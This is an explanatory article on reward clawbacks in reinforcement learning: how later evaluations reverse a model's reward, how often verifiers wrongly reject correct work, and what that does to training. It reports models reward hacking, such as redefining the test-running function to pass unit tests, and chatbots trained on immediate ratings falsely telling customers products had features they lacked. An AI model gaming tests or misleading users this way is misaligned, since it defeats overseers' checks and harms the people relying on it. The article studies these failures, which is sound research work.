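# False clawbacks: what happens when a later evaluation wrongly takes back an AI system's reward

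## What is a clawback of reward, and when is it false?

In a clawback of reward, an AI system loses credit it already received in training, after a later evaluation of the same work. The word comes from pay, where a firm reclaims a bonus once the results behind it turn out to be wrong.

A false clawback is the reversal of a reward that the work deserved. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, a model that edits and runs software by itself, to fix the way a program handles dates. The agent's patch passes every automatic test, and the training system gives it full reward. Three days later a reviewer notices that the agent also changed a test file, concludes that it rigged the tests, and cancels the reward. The reviewer may be right. But if the old test required the date format that the engineer wanted to get rid of, any correct fix had to change that test. In that case the agent did the job,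 and the clawback is false.

### Why pay first and check later

In reinforcement learning, a model responds to a task several times, a scoring procedure gives each response a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible response a probability. The scorer is often a verifier, which is a program or a second model that accepts or rejects each response. The direction and size of the adjustment depend on a response's advantage rather than directly on its reward. The advantage is how much better or worse the response scored than the others sampled for the same task.

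*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives a small working example. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems, with sixteen attempts at each problem. An attempt earned 3.0 points for passing the unit tests (short automatic checks of what a program does) and 0.5 for code that compiles. But an attempt could also pass the tests by redefining the function that runs them, regardless of the rest of its code. Without a safeguard, the model ended up exploiting this loophole in every run on the standard problem set.

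Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Honest behaviour means attempting the task as intended and not misrepresenting the result, though an honest attempt can still fail. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, counts ordinary errors and unfinished work as hacking only when the agent uses them to influence the evaluation.

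A verifier used during training has to be fast. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes four weeks of reinforcement learning in which the model Beam made over 100 million attempts at tasks, far more than any staff of reviewers could read. But some work is hard to check quickly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts mathematical proofs and formally verified code, which a machine can check, with open-ended research, which needs either a trusted worker or expensive human oversight. Some faults are discovered only later. In one example from *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for checking the work of agents that buy and sell, a legal agent drafts a contract that waives an indemnity, and the parties sign it before anyone notices.

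So a designer may want two judgements. When a task ends, the fast verifier gives a provisional reward, which a later evaluation may take back. The later evaluator, which can be a person, a model or a further test, judges the work again with more time and information. If the two judgements differ, the later evaluator can reverse the reward, with or without a further penalty, so a system that used a hack to pass the tests may not keep its reward.

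### Three ways to take a reward back

A reversal has to reach the model's training somehow, and its timing decides what it can still change.

A designer can hold the reward until the check ends. No update uses the attempt before then, so the policy trains only on the corrected reward and never learns from a credit that later disappears. The drawback is staleness. Training continues during the hold, and by the time of the verdict the current policy may differ a good deal from the one that wrote the response. Even without such a hold, Beam trained on text from a policy that was on average five versions behind the current one, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists this lag as a source of divergence. At Beam's pace, a three-day hold would keep more than ten million attempts waiting.

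The trainer can instead rewrite the reward of a stored episode, which is the record of one attempt with its task, response and score. If the training method repeatedly draws on old episodes, the later evaluator can change the recorded score, and every later draw will use the new one. Updates that the model has already made from the old score stay in its weights, the parameters that training adjusts. The rewrite also has no effect unless the episode is drawn again, which does not ordinarily happen in the on-policy training that Wong and colleagues used, where the model learns from its own fresh attempts.

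The trainer can also deduct the amount from a later update. For example, an agent that received three points for Monday's patch loses three points on Thursday. The points cancel out, but each training update changes the probability of particular responses. If the deduction is applied to whatever the model is doing on Thursday, it makes Thursday's response less likely and leaves Monday's alone. To avoid this, the trainer has to bring Monday's response back into the batch and apply the deduction to it.

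Whichever route a designer takes, they also choose how severely to treat a flagged response. The trainer can penalise the response or use screening, which drops it from training so that it counts neither for nor against the behaviour.

### Four outcomes, two rates

A reward is deserved when the response did the task as intended. An honest patch with a real defect that the tests missed doesn't deserve its reward, so taking the reward back is not a mistake. Treating the patch as a hack and adding a penalty for dishonesty would be. There are four cases, depending on whether the reward was deserved and whether the later evaluator took it back.

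| | Later evaluator keeps the reward | Later evaluator reverses the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward deserved** | Correct: share 1 − α | False clawback: share α |
| **Reward undeserved** | Missed hack or error: share 1 − τ | Justified clawback: share τ |

The false-reversal rate, α, is the share of deserved rewards that the later evaluator reverses. The detection rate, τ, is the share of undeserved rewards that it reverses. Their difference, J = τ − α, is known in statistics as Youden's index. It measures discrimination, or how well reversals separate undeserved rewards from deserved ones. An evaluator that decided each reversal by a fair coin toss would have α = τ = 0.5, and so J = 0.

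Wong and colleagues simulated hacking detectors of known quality by randomly flipping some of the true labels. If labels for hacks and honest work are equally likely to be flipped, a detector with 90% accuracy has α = 0.1, τ = 0.9 and J = 0.8. J drops to 0.4 at 70% accuracy and to zero at 50%.

α is the share of deserved rewards that an evaluator reverses, which is easily confused with the share of its reversals that are wrong. The second share also depends on how common undeserved rewards are, and they may be rare. *Occamy-1.0* reports four confirmed hacks in an audit of 4,352 recorded runs. Suppose that every run had carried a reward, that only those four were undeserved, and that a later evaluator with an α of 1% caught all four. It would also reverse about 43 deserved rewards, so more than nine in ten of its reversals would be false, even though its J would be 0.99.

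A random error does not depend on any feature of the response other than whether it is correct. A systematic error is associated with some other feature, such as the format, language or method. Reflection ran into both while preparing maths and science questions for Beam. On some questions, its model-based judge gave different rewards to the same answer on different occasions, which is close to pure noise. The maths verifier that Reflection started from expected typesetting code and did not support answers in plain-text notation, such as sqrt(13). A policy can learn to avoid an unsupported notation, but random errors have no such feature for it to avoid.

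### One mistake under two names

Papers on training use both "false negative" and "false positive" for the mistake of marking honest work as bad. A verifier tests for correctness, so a "positive" is an acceptance, and a correct answer that it rejects is a "false negative". The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the term this way when it describes repairs to the maths verifier. A hacking detector tests for cheating, so a "positive" is an alarm, and Wong and colleagues call the correct attempts that it flags "false positives". The labels also swap for the opposite mistake, so a wrong answer that a verifier accepts is a false positive, and a hack that a detector misses is a false negative.

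Anyone comparing error rates across papers therefore has to check first what each test was meant to detect. When the later evaluator is a verifier that rejects a correct answer, or a detector that flags an honest solution, the reversal is false and counts towards α.

A published false-positive rate approximates α at best, because α counts only deserved rewards and the published rate may have a broader denominator. For example, Wong and colleagues set one detector's alarm threshold to flag 5% of the non-hacking responses in a validation set. Those responses can include honest failures, which had little or no reward to lose.

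### How far such designs exist

The closest thing to a clawback in current training is a second check before the reward counts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes one for software tasks, many of which Reflection built from real changes in code repositories. For each of these, an agent wrote a verifier, and Reflection kept the task only if the verifier failed the code from before the change and passed the code from after it. Other models then acted as judges. One looked for verifiers that would reject honest work. Where practical, it wrote an alternative solution that followed the visible instructions and ran it to show that the verifier rejected it. Another tried to get incomplete solutions past the tests. Reflection discarded the tasks that failed these checks.

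During training, Beam's patch went to a separate environment for testing, so that the model could not directly carry over changes it had made to its own workspace. If the patch passed, another judge read the code and the verifier for evidence of hacking, and a patch that it classed as a successful hack got zero reward. Passing the tests therefore earned something like a provisional reward, but only very briefly, because the judge acted during scoring. In a slower, parallel analysis, other judges examined groups of attempts to check whether successful ones had exploited gaps in the tests, or whether hidden tests demanded things that the instructions did not support. When new hacks came to light during a run, Reflection removed the affected tasks. This protects later updates but does not by itself undo what the model has already learned.

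No published experiment appears to have trained a model in a setting where a later evaluation wrongly took back its reward. Much of the evidence on false clawbacks therefore has to come from related cases: verifiers that make mistakes when they first score an answer, firms that reclaim executives' pay, and the economics of courts that punish innocent people.

Delayed settlement is more familiar in commerce, where a third party may hold a payment in escrow until the seller delivers. Several proposals extend this to AI agents that trade or take on contracts. Under *TessPay* (2026), the buyer's funds stay locked until records of the agent's work prove cryptographically that it did the task, and an audit trail supports later disputes and refunds. The *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) covers purchases with delayed delivery, mainly travel bookings, and combines a temporary hold on the money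 with a refund under the seller's rules. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes keeping contract rewards in escrow until verification ends. An agent that broke its constraints would lose the reward and pay a penalty proportional to the violation, though Baxi leaves the detailed mechanism to future work.

All of these schemes move money and leave the agent's weights unchanged. An agent that forfeits a fee learns nothing from it unless someone feeds the outcome into its training or its working memory. But like any clawback in training, these schemes need a rule for missing evidence. In the insurance scheme of *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a user files a claim against an agent's provider, and if the provider sends no signed evidence within three days, the verifier settles the claim as a violation. An honest provider with a broken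 server would lose. In *Occamy-1.0*, the auditors use the opposite default. They confirm a hack only when they can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and they leave cases without evidence as unknown, for a human to review. The insurance rule allows a higher α to stop providers from avoiding claims by not responding, while the Occamy rule lowers τ somewhat.

Part of the infrastructure for clawbacks is already in use. ERC-8004 is a blockchain standard under which AI agents register an identity and collect ratings from clients. A client may later revoke a rating, which the register then marks as revoked but does not delete. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents by May 2026, but found no confirmed deployment on the main networks of the component meant to record independent checks of an agent's work.

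*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes the scheme closest to a clawback in the sense used here. It gives a long-lived personal assistant a computing budget, a bonus held in escrow for verified results, and a reserve that the assistant receives only if it stays in service for a minimum number of reviews. Su tested the scheme in a simulation of 3,000 tasks per run, where a false claim of success that an audit detects is "clawed back and recorded as a failure". Detection is more likely when the level of verification is higher and the task is easier to check. The audit rule never reverses a true claim, which amounts to setting α to zero.

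## How often is a later evaluation wrong, and why?

In the example based on the *Occamy-1.0* audit, most reversals were false because undeserved rewards were so rare. The share of reversals that are false also changes during training, as the model's behaviour changes. If 1,000 episodes each earn a provisional reward and 200 of those rewards are undeserved, a fairly good later evaluator (τ = 0.8, α = 0.05) reverses 160 of the 200. It also reverses 40 of the 800 deserved rewards, so one reversal in five is false. The table shows the same calculation for models that cheat less.

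| Undeserved rewards per 1,000 | Justified reversals | False reversals | False share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 59 | 47 | 47 | 50% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

Suppose a share p of rewards is undeserved, and a later evaluation reverses undeserved rewards at rate τ and deserved rewards at rate α. The share of reversals that are wrong is then α(1 − p) / (α(1 − p) + τp).

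The evaluator is equally accurate in every row, and an honest attempt always has a 5% chance of wrongly losing its reward. Only the model's behaviour differs, and a clawback is meant to change that behaviour. If the policy learns to stop hacking, p falls and the justified reversals disappear, while the false ones stay at 40 or 50 per thousand. So the better a clawback deters hacking, the larger the share of its reversals that are false. Someone who audited the reversals late in training might find three in four of them wrong and conclude that the evaluator had broken, although its accuracy hadn't changed. To keep the false share at one in five reversals when only 2% of rewards are undeserved, the designer would have to cut α from 5% to about 0.4%.

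When a penalty deters cheating, most of the penalties still imposed may be mistaken. Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models firms that agree to limit output but can't see what the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm cheats or when demand is weak. To discourage cheating, they start a price war whenever the price falls below a set level. In equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars still break out, all caused by weak demand. The firms can't ignore low prices, because cheating would then be profitable. The comparison with training is loose, because firms work out the rule in advance, while a policy responds only to the updates it receives. A trainer can also invest in a better signal than the market price. But if a designer abolished clawbacks because nearly all of them had become false,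 the hacking might return.

The later evaluator re-judges only what the fast verifier accepted, so the share of undeserved rewards it reviews depends partly on that verifier. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three popular rule-based maths checkers, which compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. If a checker like that granted 1,000 provisional rewards, fewer than 10 would go to wrong answers, and the evaluator in the example would make at most 8 justified reversals and about 50 false ones.

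A later evaluation is far more useful after a lenient first check than after a strict one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model checked answers to the 500 competition problems of the MATH-500 test set. It accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 correct ones. At most 332 of the answers can have been correct, so it accepted at most 251 correct answers, and at least 40% of its acceptances were mistakes. With 400 undeserved rewards per 1,000, the same later evaluator would make 320 justified reversals and 30 false ones.

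### How often checkers reject correct answers

The α of 0.05 in these examples is an assumption. The closest measurements come from verifiers that score an answer only once, and a slower evaluator with more information might make fewer errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that checkers that match answers by rule mostly err by rejecting correct work, while language models that judge answers mostly err by accepting bad work, though there are exceptions for both.

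The largest count of wrongly rejected answers comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 maths problems four times each. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. The researchers then gave the rejected answers to two different language models and counted an answer as correct only if both accepted it. About 87,000 (38.5%) passed. They checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

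The 38.5% is a share of rejections rather than α, but we can use it to make a rough estimate of α. There were about a million answers, four for each of 250,000 problems, and the checker did not reject around 770,000 of them in this way. If it correctly accepted nearly all of those, α was about 10%. If many of them failed the format check instead, α was higher.

The figures from Cai and colleagues need a similar correction. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. They report this as a rate of 10.4%, which divides by all 500 answers, including the wrong ones. If both verifiers judged the same 500 answers, at most 332 were correct. In that case, the rule-based checker rejected at least 16% of the correct answers, and the language model rejected at least 24%, in addition to accepting all those wrong answers.

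In one case, the checker rejected a correct answer because it was a decimal instead of a fraction. The problem was to find the chance that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure. The reference answer is 448/15625, and the model answered 0.028672, which is the same number.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* reports recall, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, so α is one minus recall. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper's rule-based checkers have an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics but only 0.35 to 0.58 on general-science questions, where answers are often phrases rather than numbers. A later evaluator with the same recall on science questions would take back roughly half of the rewards for correct answers.

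| Checker and task | Published figure | Share of what | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Verifier, maths (Xu and colleagues) | 38.5% wrong rejections | Rejected answers | About 10%, perhaps more |
| Rule checker, MATH-500 (Cai and colleagues) | 10.4% wrong rejections | All answers | At least 16% |
| Language model, MATH-500 (Cai and colleagues) | 16.2% wrong rejections | All answers | At least 24% |
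| Rule checkers, maths (Gupta and Joshi) | Recall 0.86–0.93 | Correct answers | 7–14% |
| Rule checkers, hard maths set Skywork-OR1 (*From Accuracy to Robustness*) | Recall as low as 0.78 | Correct answers | Up to 22% |
| Rule checkers, general science (Gupta and Joshi) | Recall 0.35–0.58 | Correct answers | 42–65% |

Nearly all of these values are above the 5% in the opening example. If α were 15% and 2% of rewards were undeserved, nine in ten reversals would be false.

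Error rates vary widely among models used as judges. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, tested AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths answers. It accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so as a later evaluator it would have a τ of 0.98 and an α of 0.39. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase could get some judges to accept responses they should have rejected. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of such responses on average, so its τ would be about 0.2 against a policy that had learned the trick. Such a judge would rarely reject honest work, but it would also catch little hacking.

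These rates also come from fixed collections of answers, but a policy's answers change as it trains. Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 hard problems and re-checked the attempts during training. Wrong rejections made up as much as 20% of all attempts on average. By the end, 46.7% of the problems had produced at least one wrong rejection for one model and 50.5% for the other. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models were trying answer formats that the checker did not recognise. Cai and colleagues sent a random tenth of the rejections to a second, model-based verifier during training, and it overturned 23% of them in one run and 27% in another. That verifier also makes mistakes, so both figures are estimates.

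Detection can also get worse over time. Zhou and colleagues (2026), another of the studies in *Checking the Checkers*, measured a verifier that works without a reference answer. As the model that wrote the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17. If a later evaluator declined in the same way while its α stayed at 0.05 and a fifth of rewards remained undeserved, the false share of its reversals would rise from 23% to 54%, even though it would take back rewards for honest attempts no more often than before. Zhou and colleagues did not measure this during reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain whether a real training run would show the same decline.

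### Code, tests and maintainers

A program can be correct in many ways, but its tests are usually written around one of them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a bug report and the code from before the fix. Its patch succeeds if it passes tests the agent never sees.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team re-checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, requiring implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In 18.8%, the tests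 were too wide, checking for functions that the description never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. The task was to make its diagrams show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original programmer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The task description doesn't mention the name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function crashes the tests before they check anything. One wide test comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The original fix dealt with three separate bugs and the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often failed the tests even though they had fixed that bug correctly.

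The 59.4% covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, and those are the most likely to be faulty. But even if the other 362 tasks were flawless, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. The figure is also a share of tasks rather than of solutions, and some correct patches will pass a faulty test by luck. The faults remained despite an expert review in 2024, when three engineers independently checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks and OpenAI kept the 500 that passed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks results on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed".

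Faulty tests can also favour a model that remembers the original fix over one that works out a correct solution by itself. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from Django's release notes. If a later evaluator used such tests to decide on clawbacks, it would take rewards from models whose correct solutions failed the tests, but not from models that passed by remembering the fix.

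OpenAI at first advised developers to move to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that marked 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Two reviews then checked the marked tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of these faults let incomplete work pass and so don't count towards α. But the two reviews examined the same tasks carefully and their counts differed by 49, which gives some idea of how much a verdict can depend on the reviewer.

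A human reviewer more closely resembles the later evaluator in a clawback. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked open-source maintainers to review patches as they normally would. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR concluded that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the share at half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

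Maintainers are not a perfect standard either, and METR's estimate already adjusts for noise in their decisions. The rate at which maintainers reject patches that a project had already merged would be a good first estimate of α for an expert human reviewer. It would still be imperfect, because maintainers can merge a patch they later regret, and may reject an old patch because the project's practices have changed.

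If a laboratory used such maintainers as later evaluators, they would cancel about half of the provisional rewards. Cancelling the reward for a working patch because of its awkward style would be wrong if the task was to fix the bug, but right if the task was to write a patch that the project would accept. METR adds that its agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, unlike human contributors, who normally can, so a rejection may only mean that a patch needed revision.

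### Wrong answer keys, missing context and changed standards

Some mistakes come from the reference answers that the evaluator uses. Zhu and Kang (2026), another of the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong to build a set of deliberately bad labels. But 16.4% of those answers were correct, because the reference was incomplete or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form. They also found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that ask for a database query. Similar faults affect standard test sets, including 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, an older coding benchmark.

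A wrong reference answer produces a systematic error, since every correct response to that question fails. More time and effort don't help if the later evaluator uses the same answer key as the first. It would repeat the mistake or, if the first verifier had been lax enough to reward a correct response that didn't match the key, wrongly take back that reward.

Writing a stricter test can introduce new errors. Rajan (2026) looked for tasks whose tests let incorrect code through, and had a language model write additional tests to close the gaps. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of these repair tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. This closely parallels a clawback, because the new tests were meant to catch work that had passed without deserving to. Running the reference solution through each new test would have exposed the defect. A designer could require this check for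 any test that can cancel a reward, but it catches only tests so strict that they reject the reference solution too, and the pylint test would have passed it.

Other mistakes arise because the evaluator knows less than the agent did. The reviewer of the date patch, for example, did not know that every correct fix had to change the test. OpenAI points out that the material in coding benchmarks comes from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, and that the description, final code and tests often don't match outside that exchange. It therefore gave its investigator agents the whole repository, so they could check whether a requirement could have been worked out from nearby code or was nowhere to be found. A later evaluator that receives only a task description and a patch cannot make that distinction, however long it takes.

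Other reversals happen because the two evaluators applied different standards, though neither made a factual mistake. The difference can be trivial. Xin (2026), in an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and ran them through four configurations of common maths checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of them. Every rewrite was correct, so each disagreement means that one of the two configurations rejected a correct answer. If a trainer granted provisional rewards using the configuration that accepts more answers, then ran the other a week later, many honest answers would lose their reward although nobody had learned anything new about them.

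The standard for judging an agent's work can easily change by accident between the first evaluation and a later one. A laboratory may update its checking software, or a reviewer may apply a guideline that came into force after the agent finished. Even an unchanged test can give a different result in a different environment. OpenAI reports that some tests in the original SWE-bench failed wrongly depending on the operating system or Python version, so a patch that passed at first could fail later because someone had upgraded the machine. The remedy is mostly for the trainer to record the versions of the task, tests and rules that applied when the agent did the work, and for the later evaluator to use them.

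### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

A later evaluator often knows how things turned out. That knowledge is the main reason to wait, but it also creates a kind of error that an immediate judge can't make.

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read short accounts of events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of several endings had been. Those who had been told which ending took place rated it as more likely than those who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a server crashed may sincerely believe that the warning signs were obvious, and conclude that the agent was careless or had hidden what it knew.

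Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied a related error in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). They described medical decisions and gambles to students, along with the results, and asked how good the thinking behind each decision had been. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. Those who were asked said the outcome should not count, but it influenced their ratings anyway.

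The size of this problem for a clawback depends on how much luck the task involves. Suppose an agent has to choose a supplier, and careful choices lead to late deliveries 10% of the time and careless choices 30% of the time. The later evaluator cancels the reward whenever a delivery is late. Even though it has the facts right, it cancels the reward for 10% of careful choices (α) and only 30% of careless ones (τ), so J is 0.2.

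Because reinforcement learning averages over many attempts, training on outcomes still favours careful choices, which keep their reward 90% of the time, over careless ones, which keep it 70% of the time. The signal is noisy, so learning takes more attempts. This argument works when the evaluator only takes back the reward. It works less well when the evaluator adds a penalty for misconduct, since the agent did nothing wrong and the penalty is based on a false belief about what it could have known. It also fails for rare and serious accidents, because a training run may contain too few of them to average over.

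A trainer can fairly easily measure whether language models share these biases when they act as judges. People can't forget an outcome on request, as Fischhoff's participants showed, but a trainer can leave the outcome out of a model's prompt. The trainer could ask the model to judge decisions that people already agree were sound, once with the outcome and once without it. Comparing the verdicts would show how many reversals come from the outcome alone.

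### What a later judgement gains

Immediate evaluation can also go wrong, and in some tasks its failures are worse. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that give advice. These are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare responses and the chatbot learns to produce what they prefer. People normally give their ratings when a conversation ends, before they can know whether the advice was good. They have to predict whether it was, based partly on what the chatbot has just told them. A chatbot can therefore raise its ratings by making people too optimistic.

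The theory behind *RLHS* distinguishes two values an evaluator might report. Let U be the benefit the user eventually gets, s the true state of the world, and z the user's state of mind after the conversation.

- The foresight value is the average of U when s follows the user's beliefs, b(s | z).
- The hindsight value is the average of U when s follows a separate model of the world, P(s | w), where w is the information that this world model has.

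The chatbot can change z by what it says, so it can raise the foresight value without helping anyone. It can't change w this way if the trainer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input. Liang and colleagues show that giving evaluators this kind of hindsight generally reduces misalignment and improves the user's utility, even when the AI system's own world model simulates the outcomes. That model may be mistaken, but its mistakes don't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the truth.

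Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated shop, and also on restaurant recommendations and advice about courses. The chatbot could see a table of facts about three products, but the customer had to ask it about them. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought a product that lacked a required feature got −1. A customer who bought a suitable product got the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, both played the customer who judged the service and simulated what happened after the purchase. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice and trained two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots.

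When the simulated customer gave its rating at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose through training while true utility fell. In the shop, utility ended below zero, meaning that customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. When the customer saw a simulated outcome before rating the service, satisfaction and utility rose together, and utility ended above zero. In one example, a customer wanted a screen with 8K resolution, which none of the three products had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight truthfully said that none did.

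Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with real people. Participants who used the chatbot trained with hindsight made objectively better choices and were more satisfied. Although the models were trained only on shopping, the training appeared to carry over to other tasks, since the same models did better on tests of truthfulness, invented facts and flattery.

This is good evidence that an evaluator should wait, but it is not evidence about clawbacks. Under RLHS the evaluator judges once, after the outcome, so it never takes back a reward. The theory concerns the incentive to deceive and puts no limit on α. A world model that wrongly predicted a bad result would still lower the rating of honest advice, however the chatbot phrased it. Ignoring the phrasing prevents manipulation but does not protect an honest chatbot from the error.

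The experiments are also a favourable case for hindsight. In the simulated shop, the outcome mostly reveals a fact settled before the customer bought anything, such as whether the screen has 8K resolution. The chatbot already knew that fact, so a bad outcome is strong evidence of bad advice. In the supplier example, nobody could have known when the agent chose that the delivery would be late. Evidence about facts the AI already knew raises τ with little effect on α, while evidence about events it could not have foreseen can raise both.

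The value of waiting depends on what the evaluator learns in the meantime. More evidence removes an error when it supplies a fact about the work, such as what the product was, whether the agent's report was true, or why the old date test had to change. It leaves an error in place when the earlier and later evaluators rely on the same faulty answer key. It can add errors when it reflects luck after the work was done, or when it arrives with a newer standard. A designer can therefore have the evaluator give two verdicts. The first is on whether the result was good, and it can justify cancelling the reward. The second is on whether the agent acted honestly on what it knew at the time. Only this second verdict can justify a penalty for misconduct, and the evaluator should reach it without seeing the outcome.

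## What does a false clawback do to the model being trained?

One false clawback makes the model slightly less likely to give that honest response again. A training run contains many responses, so the finished model depends on the average rewards for honest and dishonest work, and on whether the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern.

### How mistakes shrink the gap in reward

Suppose each provisional reward is one point and a reversal sets it to zero. The later evaluator leaves a deserved reward in place with probability 1 − α, so honest work earns 1 − α points on average. It leaves an undeserved reward in place with probability 1 − τ. The gap between them is

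(1 − α) − (1 − τ) = τ − α = J.

A perfect evaluator would keep every deserved reward and reverse every undeserved one, which gives a gap of one point. Mistakes multiply that gap by J. With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.8, honest work earns 0.95 points and undeserving work earns 0.20, so the gap is 0.75. If each reversal also carries a penalty of c points, the gap becomes (1 + c)J, so a penalty can widen the gap but can't change its sign.

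The sign of J matters because training makes higher-scoring responses more probable. If J is above zero, honest work gets more reward on average than hacking, and the policy moves towards it. If J is zero, both get the same average reward, so the reversals don't move the policy towards either. If J is below zero, for example when an evaluator reverses 30% of honest rewards but only 20% of rewards for hacks, hacking gets more reward on average and the policy moves towards hacking.

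Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method. GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the group sampled for the same task and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Let p be the probability that the model gives a bad response to a task, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate. With only one kind of good response and one kind of bad response, p changes over time as

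dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so p falls towards zero when J is positive, changes only by chance drift when J is zero, and rises towards one when J is negative. As long as J is positive, mistakes change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". The result assumes random errors, small updates and fresh responses from the current model.

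The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems with eight attempts at each. A program checked each attempt, and the researchers then flipped some of the program's verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate test problems at the first attempt.

| Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J | Solved after training |
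|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model still improved when the verifier rejected seven in ten correct answers, but it lost nearly all its ability when J was only slightly below zero. The length of its answers may explain part of that loss, because a failing model tends to write longer answers, and the training software gave zero reward to any answer it had to cut off.

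A clawback adds a second check, and the policy learns from their combined result. Suppose the fast verifier accepts every correct response and a share f of the wrong ones. J is then 1 − f without clawbacks and (1 − α) − f(1 − τ) with them, so clawbacks raise J only if fτ is greater than α. For the evaluator with α = 0.05 and τ = 0.8, clawbacks raise J from 0.60 to 0.87 if the verifier accepts 40% of wrong responses, but lower it from 0.99 to 0.95 if the verifier accepts only 1% of them.

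The later evaluator can still be useful after a strict verifier, because f can change. If the policy discovers a hack, nearly all its wrong responses may start to pass. The clawback then does more good than its false reversals do harm, though it may have been slightly harmful before the hack.

### One reversal in a group of sixteen

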